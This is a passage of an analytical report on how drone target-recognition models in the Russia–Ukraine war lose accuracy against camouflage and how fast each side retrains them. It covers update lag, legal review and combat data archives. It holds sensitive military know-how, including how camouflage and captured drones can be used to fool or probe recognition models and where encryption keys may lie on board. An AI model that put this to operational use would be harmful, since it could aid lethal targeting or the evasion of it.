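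A small amount of labelling may work better, and it doesn't need new software. Suppose a person goes through a random sample of recent footage with the model's boxes hidden and marks 50 trucks. A model with 80% recall should have found about 40 of them. At 55% recall, as in the example of the half-repainted fleet, it would have found about 27, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance.

### Adapting a model without new labels

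Software can also limit the damage before a new model is ready. Ngu and colleagues ran their detectors in simulated bad weather with error-detection rules that discard probable mistakes. One rule is that a pedestrian and a vehicle shouldn't overlap. The software learned the rules from the original training data, so nobody had to label pictures of the new conditions.

The rules raised the clear-weather detector's precision from 16% to 54% in the hardest mixed-weather test, while recall fell from 14% to 13%. In the two easier tests, precision rose from 35% to 62% and from 50% to 65%, while recall fell by 2 and 5 percentage points. The rules made no difference to detectors trained on rain, fog or blowing leaves, which had done better on the hardest test without them.

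Discarding detections under these rules would spare an operator many false alarms, but it can't reveal a target that the model missed. In the hardest test, the model still missed 87% of the objects. The rules therefore help more when the model mistakes puddles and wrecks for targets than when camouflage hides a real one.

Ngu and colleagues suggest test-time training, in which a model adjusts itself to unlabelled pictures while in use, as one possible improvement. The model could, for example, treat its most confident detections as correct labels. That may work for fog, which affects every vehicle, but it could make the model worse at finding camouflaged trucks, because each adjustment would treat the ones it missed as background.

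### Project AMMO

The US Navy has published figures on how much it shortened part of the lag. Its Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) updates the models that underwater drones use to find mines with sonar. These models need frequent retraining because a mine looks different on sand than on rock or among debris.

The Defense Innovation Unit hired five software companies in 2022, and by April 2024 each had deployed its part of the system, according to Verdict. Major Nick Ksiazek, who led the project, told Bloomberg in 2024 that getting a new model onto the underwater drones used to take six months and now took less than a week. The Navy can now send a model to a drone when it surfaces, without taking it out of the water. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the Navy demonstrated the change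 at an exercise in autumn 2023 and that it cut the time needed by 97%, which matches a drop from six months to about six days.

Domino, one of the five companies, reports a larger reduction in time. In its *What the Navy AI and Data Strategy Asks of Defense Programs*, retraining fell from 12 months to six days, and deployment from six months to six days. If deployment starts only after retraining finishes, the two take 12 days in total. With a countermeasure every 42 days and the same invented accuracies, that lag would give an average accuracy of about 69%, whereas the old system would never have caught up.

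Nobody has published the models' detection accuracy before or after the change, so AMMO is evidence only of how quickly the models can be updated. Bloomberg reported that the project also helped halve the time needed to search the seabed, and that missions became two days shorter and needed 10 fewer sailors. Those gains could come mostly from using software to analyze the sonar images at all, rather than from updating it quickly.

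Several of the steps that cause the lag are also easier in minehunting. The Navy often knows which sea its drones will go to, so it can collect images there before it needs them. An underwater drone, unlike an attack drone, normally comes back with its recordings. An enemy cannot repaint a mine already on the seabed, though it can lay a different type next time. In April 2025 Domino and its partners received a further $16.5 million to continue the work and extend it beyond mines, according to Axios. Targets that move and change their appearance would be a harder test.

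### Forgetting old targets

Retraining a model on only the latest pictures can make it worse at recognising everything else. If none of the new examples shows a howitzer in summer, training can overwrite the network weights that helped to detect one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It is dangerous in war because the enemy can reuse an old disguise, and the landscape will change back with the seasons.

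Retraining a model on new data doesn't always make it forget what it learned from older data. In *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Ovcharov (2026) retrained language models on Ukrainian court decisions in date order, first from before the war with Russia began in 2014, then from 2014–2021, and then from 2022 onwards. The general-purpose models gained 16.5–19.0 percentage points on the newest decisions and 1.8–6.2 points on the oldest. However, court decisions are very different from drone video, and each period covered several years of decisions. An urgent military update might use only a few hundred pictures of one paint scheme, which makes forgetting more likely.

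The usual safeguard is to train the model on a mix of older and new pictures and test it on both. The extra night of training adds very little to a lag of several weeks.

### How much testing an update needs

Measuring a recall of about 80% to within 4 points takes roughly 400 separate trucks. With 100 trucks, the margin is about 8 points, so a team in a hurry could easily mistake a mediocre update for a good one.

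A team can also waste time by testing for the wrong thing. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology*, some scores were poor because the model's bounding box left out a vehicle's gun barrel while the annotator's included it. That difference wouldn't matter to a drone crew that only needs to know where the vehicle is.

Testing an update delays it, but a few days of delay reduce accuracy less than they seem to. With T at 42 days and the same accuracies, three extra days lower the average by about 3 points. A faulty update that cut accuracy to 20% for the 35 days until the next one would lower the average over the cycle by 50 points. The test is therefore worth doing if it catches every such fault and more than about 6% of updates have one. If engineers could find and repair the fault within a week, the loss would be only 10 points, and the threshold would rise to nearly 30% of updates.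 One way to find faults quickly is to install an update on a few drones first.

Long approvals reduce accuracy much more. American military software needs an authority to operate, an official decision that it is safe to use. Patt testified that this can take months or even years. If approval added just 30 days to a 7-day lag, average accuracy in the example would fall from 73% to 45%. At the same hearing, Richard Murray of the California Institute of Technology said that an approval taking more than about a day is a problem. Ellen Lord, a former head of Pentagon procurement, wanted officials to manage risk instead of trying to eliminate it. All three witnesses favoured continuous authorisation, in which officials approve a process of automatic checks and any update that passes them can go out.

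They had good reasons, but their examples were mostly ordinary software, where a failed check usually points to a specific fault. A recognition model can pass every security check and still mistake a school bus for an army truck. Murray also made an exception for embedded flight-control code, which nobody should change every day. A model that only marks objects for an operator can probably tolerate quick updates, but one that chooses what a drone attacks is more like flight-control code. The average-accuracy formula is a poor guide for such a model because finding more tanks later doesn't make up for a strike on civilians.

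### Whether each update needs a legal review

Approving software to run is separate from deciding whether a weapon is lawful. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires the protocol's parties, including Ukraine and Russia, to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The article doesn't define "new" or mention software updates.

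A weapon may need a fresh review after retraining because retraining can change what it attacks even when nothing else about it changes. For example, a model retrained to ignore paint may flag more civilian trucks, so its error rate would differ from the one the lawyers relied on when they approved the earlier version. Small updates can also add up. After a year of retraining every six weeks, a drone may behave very differently from the one the lawyers examined, even if no single update looked important.

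However, a weapon whose model has been retrained to recognize a new paint scheme still has the same warhead and the same kind of target. A full review of every update might take longer than the interval between enemy countermeasures, and soldiers would meanwhile be using the old model, which is known to make more mistakes. If the old model now raises more false alarms, the delay could also put civilians at greater risk.

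A reasonable compromise would be for lawyers to approve the limits within which a model may change: a list of target types, a maximum rate of false alarms on civilian vehicles, and a set of tests that every version must pass. Retraining on new pictures of trucks already on the list wouldn't need another review, but adding people as a target type or letting the drone attack without an operator's approval would. This works only if the tests include plenty of civilian vehicles filmed where the drones fly, and a dataset built to find Russian equipment may not have enough.

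## Whether the race leaves either side a lasting information advantage

An army has an information advantage when it knows more about the enemy's positions and movements than the enemy knows about the army's. A good recognition model can provide this advantage, but the enemy's next countermeasure may remove it within weeks. Strategists disagree about whether any of the advantage lasts after several rounds of adaptation.

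### Three views of a temporary lead

The American strategist Edward Luttwak argued in *Strategy: The Logic of War and Peace* (1987) that war has a paradoxical logic because the enemy reacts. In war, a narrow, muddy road may be better than a wide, paved one because the enemy expects an advance along the paved road and defends it. Likewise, a very effective weapon gives the enemy a strong reason to find a counter, while a mediocre one may stay useful for years because nobody bothers to counter it. On this view, the enemy's reactions tend to cancel any advantage, and once a model can find most of the enemy's trucks, the enemy will soon change how they look.

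Luttwak's logic puts no limit on how long the reaction takes, so an advantage may still last long enough to win a battle. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Killing machines* (2025) reports that Luttwak wrote in 2023 that drones wouldn't decide the war in Ukraine, and objects that drones had undoubtedly changed the rules of war. Both claims may be right, since new rules that apply to both armies need not favour either.

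Mykhailo Fedorov argued for a more durable advantage when he opened Ukraine's combat data to allies in March 2026, saying that Ukraine had to outperform Russia "in every technological cycle" (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026, *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*). That aim implies that each model will go out of date. The capacity to replace models could last, but it depends on fresh data, engineers near the front and quick approvals. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025) likewise argue that anyone who wants to learn from Ukraine's drones should first study the people behind them.

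In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay describe machine learning as a way to lower the price of prediction, by which they mean filling in missing information, such as the label for a picture. When one thing gets cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheap cameras once raised the demand for film. Prediction requires data. It also requires judgment, which means deciding what matters and which mistakes are worth risking. A model can give a vehicle near a village a score of 0.41, but somebody has to decide whether that is high enough to attack. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to make people more important in war, and they expect enemies to attack each other's data.

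Luttwak and Fedorov could both be right if every model soon loses its advantage but one army always replaces its models first. They disagree about whether the enemy can also overcome that army's lead in replacing models.

### Whether old footage keeps its value

People who trade in combat footage seem to expect it to stay useful. MIT Technology Review's *Data from drones in Ukraine is fueling a new Wild West marketplace* predicts that the data will far outlast the wars that produced it. In June 2026 Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company that labels data, added more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from Ukraine to its library for training AI, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from ‘half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage’* (2026). Approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries can get access. The company also holds the US geospatial agency's labelling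 contract, which supports Maven. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, didn't disclose where the footage came from or which defence customers the company works with.

Kant describes the 500,000 hours of footage as already labelled. At 30 frames a second, that is 54 billion frames, and labelling them all by hand at 30 seconds each would take 450 million hours. Either people labelled only a small sample, or software must have drawn most of the boxes. If software drew them, the labels leave out whatever it missed, so the number of hours is a poor guide to how much a model could learn about well-hidden vehicles.

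How long footage stays useful depends on what a developer wants to teach the model. Laffey, a drone entrepreneur quoted in The New Republic's *The Horrifying, AI-Enhanced Future of War Is Here*, says that teaching a drone to fly into something takes "thousands and thousands of hours of FPV drones flying into something". Old footage should remain useful for this, because a truck grows larger in the picture in much the same way whatever its paint. UNITED24 Media lists other things that training data needs to cover, including a tank from different angles and a drone's behaviour under electronic warfare. Footage of the drone may go out of date sooner than footage of the tank, because jamming may change within a month, while the tank's hull will look much the same in five years.

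The best evidence that old data keeps some value comes from Zvook, where an hour of small-drone recordings was enough only because the researchers also had many hours of older recordings of other aircraft. Drone video probably works in a similar way, so that a few thousand new pictures can update a model trained on old footage.

Steckler and Winter-Levy accept that battlefield data loses value as a conflict changes, but argue that Ukraine still has leverage. Partners can train on the data without taking the videos away, and a partner who leaves loses access to the new footage needed to keep its models current. Enabled Intelligence's collection weakens this argument a little, because if half a million hours of footage are available elsewhere, the ministry's control over access matters mainly for recent footage.

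Depreciation has a less welcome consequence for Ukraine, because it also shrinks a head start. Suppose one army has collected footage at a steady rate for four years when its enemy starts collecting at the same rate. If footage loses half its value every *h* years, then after *t* years the latecomer's archive is worth this share of the leader's:

(1 − 0.5^(t/h)) / (1 − 0.5^((t+4)/h))

| How fast footage loses value | Latecomer's share after 1 year | After 2 years |
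|---|---|---|
| Never | 20% | 33% |
| Half every 3 years | 30% | 49% |
| Half every 6 months | 75% | 94% |

The values of *h* are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. If footage ages slowly, Ukraine's archive gives it a long lead, but partners who have trained on the archive have less reason to come back. Faster aging means they have to come back, but it also lets Russia catch up in a year or two, so Fedorov's policy can't get the full benefit of both a long lead and partners who keep needing new footage.

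A large gap in data may produce only a small gap in accuracy. Zvook's new models scored about a point higher with ten times as many clips of small drones.

### Whether Ukrainian data works in other wars

Kant told DefenseScoop that the footage covers every weather condition and terrain type, but Ukraine has no jungle. Maven's early models show how much accuracy can drop when the landscape changes.

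Steckler and Winter-Levy argue that American and Israeli combat data can't replace Ukraine's footage of two large armies fighting under constant drone attack, because those data come mostly from overhead surveillance and operations against weaker opponents. By the same reasoning, Ukrainian footage is of limited use elsewhere. In a war over Taiwan, a model would have to recognise Chinese ships at sea, and pictures of trucks on roads near Donetsk would be of little help.

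Footage of Shahed-type drones should transfer much better. Iran designed the Shahed and Russia builds its own versions, so interceptors over the Gulf and over Kharkiv have to recognize nearly the same shape, usually against the sky. During the Iran war, the United States and its Gulf partners turned to Kyiv for help against these drones, Steckler and Winter-Levy report. According to Militarnyi's *Pentagon to Buy $500 Million Worth of AI Drones*, the Pentagon has also signed a $500 million contract for AI-equipped drones with Perennial Autonomy, the maker of the Hornet. They include types used by American forces under Central Command, which covers the Middle East. The contract shows that the buyers expect the technology to work in both regions, but confirming this would take accuracy scores from each.

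Being at war and having plenty of sensors aren't enough to give an army useful data. US warships produce about 150 terabytes of raw sensor data a day, but the navy's surface forces capture only "minuscule percentages" of it, according to their chief technology officer, quoted by Steckler and Winter-Levy. Ukraine's lead over its allies therefore comes partly from organising the storage and labelling of its data, which the allies could do too.

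### Encryption, capture and parallel development

CSIS argues that encryption helps Ukraine keep its lead. According to its study of autonomous warfare, an enemy can copy a captured drone's hardware within weeks, but encrypted software is much harder to reverse engineer. The study draws on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, who have an incentive to believe their systems are secure. Still, the one well-documented case supports them, since Russian forces took apart a Hornet without obtaining its recognition software.

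Encryption scrambles the model's weights, and the chip needs a key to unscramble them. A drone that has to work without a radio link can't fetch the key in flight, so the key, or most of what the chip needs to reconstruct it, has to be on board. A skilled engineer with an intact drone can search for it there. A PIN that the pilot enters before take-off, as with VGI-9, makes the search harder because part of the secret needn't be stored on the drone.

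A secret also has to last only as long as it is useful. If the developer replaces a model every two months, an enemy who takes three months to extract it gets an old version. That version might still reveal weaknesses in the new one, because developers usually adapt an existing model instead of starting again.

Russia can learn a lot about how to fool a drone's model without extracting anything from it. If its engineers captured a drone that still worked, they could point its camera at trucks in different paint and see which ones it marked. Even without a working drone, the army can keep track of which of its trucks are destroyed.

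Ukraine has used captured equipment in a similar way. *Ukraine's Homegrown Drones*, a summary of a Washington Post report from the second year of the war, describes how the authorities gave domestic companies access to captured Russian jammers. To defeat a jammer, a company needs to know its frequencies and power, and it can measure both without copying the jammer's software.

The larger threat to Ukraine's lead is that Russia can build its own models. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers increasingly start from open-source software and existing computer-vision models. Russian developers can download many of the same ones. Russia's Lancet had automatic lock-on before Ukraine's drones did, and a June 2026 video by the drone maker General Cherry showed an AI-equipped Russian Molniya being shot down over Zaporizhzhia, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large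 Video Dataset*.

Ideas are even harder to protect than software. Russia was the first to field fibre-optic drones, in 2024, and Ukraine then adopted them, according to International Policy Digest. Anyone who found the cable could work out the principle. Encryption probably slows the copying of particular models, but those models are a small part of what Russia needs to catch up.

### Russia's combat-data platform

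On 12 October 2026 Russia's defence ministry announced a service that gives drone developers access to recorded combat footage for training what it calls military neural networks. The ministry said this would improve the armed forces' "resilience and adaptability", according to the English version of its statement in Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so its report is good evidence of the ministry's claims but poor evidence of whether the service works.

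According to Zvezda, the ministry's own television channel, the service stores prepared video from FPV drones, other quadcopters and fixed-wing drones. More than 40 organisations that train neural networks have joined, according to Dmitry Shcherbinin, the deputy defence minister in charge. Zvezda also reports that specialists created a single classification scheme so that every developer uses the same categories. Developers upload their results, the service checks that they are complete and follow the scheme, and the ministry can then use them to train its own networks.

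This closely resembles what Ukraine built. A common labeling scheme addresses inconsistent labels, a problem Maven had and Avengers tackled with written standards. The uploads could be especially valuable, because if one company labels 5,000 pictures of a new Ukrainian vehicle, the ministry can add them to its own training data without its engineers repeating the work.

The accounts differ on what the archive contains. Zvezda describes footage of the results of drone attacks, while Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper, describes footage of successful attacks. Suppose 100 drones attack and 40 hit, and most of the 60 misses involve nets, smoke or a wreck that the pilot mistook for a working tank. An archive of the 40 hits would teach a model to follow targets that drones can already hit, but would contain few examples of the things that defeat drones or of the false targets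 that a model has to learn to ignore. It would be much more useful for terminal guidance than for finding hidden vehicles.

Rossiyskaya Gazeta also writes that new drones will leave the factory with information about enemy targets built in. The newspaper presents this as a strength, but it will be one only if the army can quickly update that information at the front.

Ukraine made its announcement on 12 March and Russia on 12 October, but Ukraine's lead is longer than those seven months. Its team began labelling footage in 2022, and companies were already training models inside the ministry's system when CSIS described it in 2025. Russia also had plenty of footage before October, but it had no integrated system like Delta, and its new service fills part of that gap.

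Forty Russian organisations is a respectable number, given that more than 100 Ukrainian companies have access to the Brave1 Dataroom and more than 30 were working with Avengers Labs. But counts of users don't measure how good the data are, and the Russian accounts give neither the archive's size nor the accuracy of any model trained on it. The platform is good evidence that Russia can copy the institutions behind Ukraine's models, but not yet that it can retrain models as fast as Ukraine does.

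### How fast the Russian army learns

Several Ukrainian defence executives believe their lead is shrinking. In CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, they said that Russian forces used to take a month or more to adapt to a new Ukrainian technology and might now need as little as two or three days.

That almost certainly doesn't apply to recognition models. If it did, Ukraine would be in serious trouble, since Zvook's team needs a week just to collect recordings. The executives were talking about new tactics as well as new technology, and a unit can move its trucks to another road or change a radio frequency in an afternoon. "As little as" also describes the fastest cases. The striped trucks are a better guide to how long camouflage takes. Hornets were hitting vehicles 65 kilometres behind the front by mid-April 2026, and the first photographs of stripes appeared on 30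 May, more than six weeks later.

Kofman (2024), in *Assessing Russian Military Adaptation in 2023*, draws partly on six trips to Ukraine and many interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. He finds that Russian forces adapted fairly quickly in their use of drones and electronic warfare. By late 2023 they were better at combining reconnaissance, artillery and jamming to hit targets as they appeared. But they still couldn't turn these improvements into large breakthroughs, and they continued to take heavy losses when they attacked.

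That pattern matters for both Luttwak and Fedorov. Russia seems to learn fastest when a unit sees the result at once, as when a jammer brings down a drone, and units would see the results of most countermeasures to recognition models just as quickly. Russia can also spread new practices. Kofman writes that after the battle for Bakhmut, assault tactics that the Wagner mercenary group had used there spread across the regular army. A central data platform suits an army that learns this way, because the platform can pass one developer's work to everyone else. But Kofman's study covers a year when AI guidance was rare, so it can't show how quickly Russia retrains models.

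Ukraine's system grew from the bottom up. According to the earlier CSIS study, private engineers work with soldiers in workshops near the front and in mobile repair vans, where they can see how their systems perform in combat. Ukraine's government chose not to regulate military AI, which keeps approvals quick. Volunteers started Delta in 2016, and it became the standard battlefield map, while bureaucracy and corruption undermined Dzvin, an official system that promised similar abilities. Russia could probably copy Ukraine's labelling scheme more easily than it could copy this contact between programmers and soldiers.

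But Ukraine could also lose the people and habits behind its models. CSIS found that many volunteer teams ran on tiny budgets and donations, that some engineers had left the country and that the government had no long-term strategy for military AI. A lead that depends on several hundred overworked engineers could end because they leave or run out of money, even if Russian camouflage doesn't improve. The evidence so far supports Fedorov's view that the capacity to retrain models lasts longer than any single model, but it doesn't show that Ukraine will keep more of that capacity than Russia.

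### Larger models and more sensors

Luttwak's cycle would slow down if models could stay accurate against disguises that were not in their training data. Large models trained on a wide variety of pictures might do this better than small ones.

There is little evidence from combat that small models lose less accuracy than large ones when the enemy adapts. The Avengers team's good experience with small models doesn't show this, because a small model can be more accurate at first and still lose more accuracy when the enemy repaints its trucks. The right test would train a small and a large model on the same data, film the same trucks before and after repainting, and compare how far each model's recall falls.

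Hardware also limits the choice. The Vector, a reconnaissance drone made by Germany's Quantum Systems, carries day and night cameras and an Nvidia computer, according to CSIS. Its makers can afford these because the drone is supposed to come back. An FPV drone explodes, so its chip has to be cheap. Janes reports that one of the first projects in Britain's agreement with Ukraine is to develop low-power AI chips for drones. These could eventually let expendable drones run larger models.

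Developers could also keep the large model on a server and use it to label footage for the small models. This would shorten the labeling stage of retraining without changing the drones. However, the small models would learn to miss what the large one misses, such as guns under nets.

Adding sensors is more promising, because a disguise that works against one sensor may not work against another. Suppose 100 striped trucks use a road, and a daylight model finds 30 of them while a thermal model finds 70. If their misses are unrelated, both models miss 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of the trucks. Software that accepts a detection from either model therefore finds 79 trucks, while software that requires both to agree finds 21.

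Accepting a detection from either model also combines their false alarms. If each model raises 20, all in different places, the combined system raises 40. Its precision is then 79 out of 119, or 66%, compared with 78% for the thermal model alone. The system finds nine more trucks but raises 20 more false alarms, which may or may not be worthwhile. The gain shrinks further if the enemy adapts to both sensors together, for example with a net that also blocks heat. If the daylight camera misses every truck that the thermal camera misses, the combined system still finds only 70 trucks.

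Two cases from Ukraine suggest that different sensors do help. Thermal cameras let drones see Russian vehicles in fog, and radar crews use Zvook's microphones to decide when to switch on their radars. Another British project will use Ukrainian data to turn fibre-optic cables into AI-enabled sensors, according to Janes. If these pick up vibrations, as many existing fibre-optic sensors do, repainting a truck will not hide it from them, but driving it along another road will.

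CSIS points out that combining data from different sources is difficult, especially when several teams and outside companies process them. Models that use several sensors probably lose accuracy more slowly, because the enemy has to change more things at once, but nobody seems to have published a combat test of this. Each extra sensor also adds cost and another model to keep up to date.

### Human judgment and attacks on data

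AI has already made piloting skill less valuable in Ukraine. According to CSIS, operators need between 30 minutes and a day to learn to use drones with autonomous functions, while manual piloting requires many flight hours. This is consistent with Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument that AI makes human judgment more important, because steering a drone is closer to prediction than to judgment. Once software can steer, the operator contributes mainly by choosing what to hit and noticing when the software is wrong.

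A model may miss a truck painted with stripes, while a person can see at once that it's probably Russian. The person adds little once the model has been trained on the paint pattern, but a great deal in the weeks before that. CSIS also reports that AI can counter decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye. If so, the operator and the model are each useful when the other fails, and it is best to let either flag a target but have a person decide. That is roughly the current practice, as Yurii Myronenko described it to UNITED24 Media.

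That practice may not last. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI might be leading combat decisions as early as 2027, NPR reports. An army short of soldiers will be tempted to allow this. If it does, Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument implies that the enemy will gain more from each new disguise, because nobody will catch the model's mistakes.

Their prediction about attacks on data is harder to assess. Both armies guard their footage. The Russian ministry says its service uses certified protection, encryption and user authentication, and Ukraine doesn't let developers take videos away. These precautions are weak evidence for the prediction, because armies protected their secrets long before machine learning. There are no reports of successful data poisoning in this war, and the Dutch experiment suggests that it would be difficult on a large dataset. Decoys and jamming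 spoil training data every day, but mostly as a side effect of protecting vehicles and guns.

### What a beaten model still costs the enemy

Even if a countermeasure fully restores the enemy's safety, the effort it takes leaves the enemy with less capacity for other tasks. Military analysts call this virtual attrition because the enemy loses capacity without losing equipment.

Detours can sharply reduce deliveries even if no drone ever hits a truck. Suppose 100 trucks each drive ten hours a day and a round trip takes four hours. Together they make 250 trips a day. If drones force them onto a route that takes six hours, they make only about 167. The army loses a third of its deliveries, as it would if a third of its trucks were destroyed.

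Guarding roads also takes many people. The Azov officer described a shotgun post every 50 metres. At that spacing, 100 kilometres of road needs 2,000 posts, and three shifts a day require 6,000 people, who can't fight elsewhere. The officer didn't say how much road Russia guards this way.

Repainting takes less work, but it may still take Russia more work than retraining takes Ukraine. In an invented example, 5,000 trucks need four hours of work each, or 20,000 hours in all. Ukraine labels 3,000 pictures at 30 seconds each, which takes 25 hours, and spends five minutes updating each of 10,000 drones, which takes about 830 hours. Even with several hundred hours of engineers' time added, Ukraine does less than a tenth as much work as Russia. Russia could reduce its work by painting only the trucks on the most dangerous roads, but it would still have to paint each of those trucks, while Ukraine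 can use one set of labeled pictures for every drone.

Luttwak's logic allows this kind of lasting benefit because it comes from the enemy's reaction. It would persist even if each new model worked for only a few weeks, as long as Russia kept having to respond. Ukraine would gain even if a Russian countermeasure failed, because Russia would have wasted the effort.

Only part of this burden is due to AI, however. Russia would need nets, guards and detours even if humans piloted all of Ukraine's drones. The stripes are the only measure that Russian bloggers linked specifically to recognition software, and they are among the cheapest. Ukraine bears a similar burden. Russian fibre-optic drones lie in wait beside Ukrainian supply roads, and as Russian models improve, Ukrainian crews will have to hide their vehicles from software too.

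### What would prove each view wrong

Luttwak's view is the hardest to refute because its defenders can always say that the enemy hasn't reacted yet, so any test of it needs a deadline. If one army kept a clear lead for two years despite several serious attempts to counter it, advantages would not be cancelling out in any useful sense. The Ukrainian ministry's claim that its system finds 70% of targets would be relevant if the ministry measured that rate every month on a random sample of new footage, with experts searching for targets the model had missed. The test would also need a comparable figure for Russia to show whether either side had a lead.

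Fedorov's view would fail if more data and shorter approvals stopped making a difference. One test is to compare when each new disguise appeared with when updated models at the front had recovered most of their accuracy. If he is right, Ukraine should recover faster than Russia over ten such disguises on each side, and its lead in days shouldn't shrink. If Russia closed the gap within a year of opening its platform, the capacity to retrain would be just another advantage the enemy can copy.

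Researchers could use recorded footage to test Goldfarb and Lindsay's claim about judgment. They would compare the mistakes a model makes when choosing targets alone with those operators make when choosing with its help, before and after a new disguise appears. The results would weaken the claim if the operators' advantage didn't grow when the disguise changed, or if it disappeared as models improved. The claim that data will become a target would be wrong if both armies depended on these models for years and neither tried to steal, destroy or corrupt the other's training data. Outsiders may not be able to check that until the archives open after the war.
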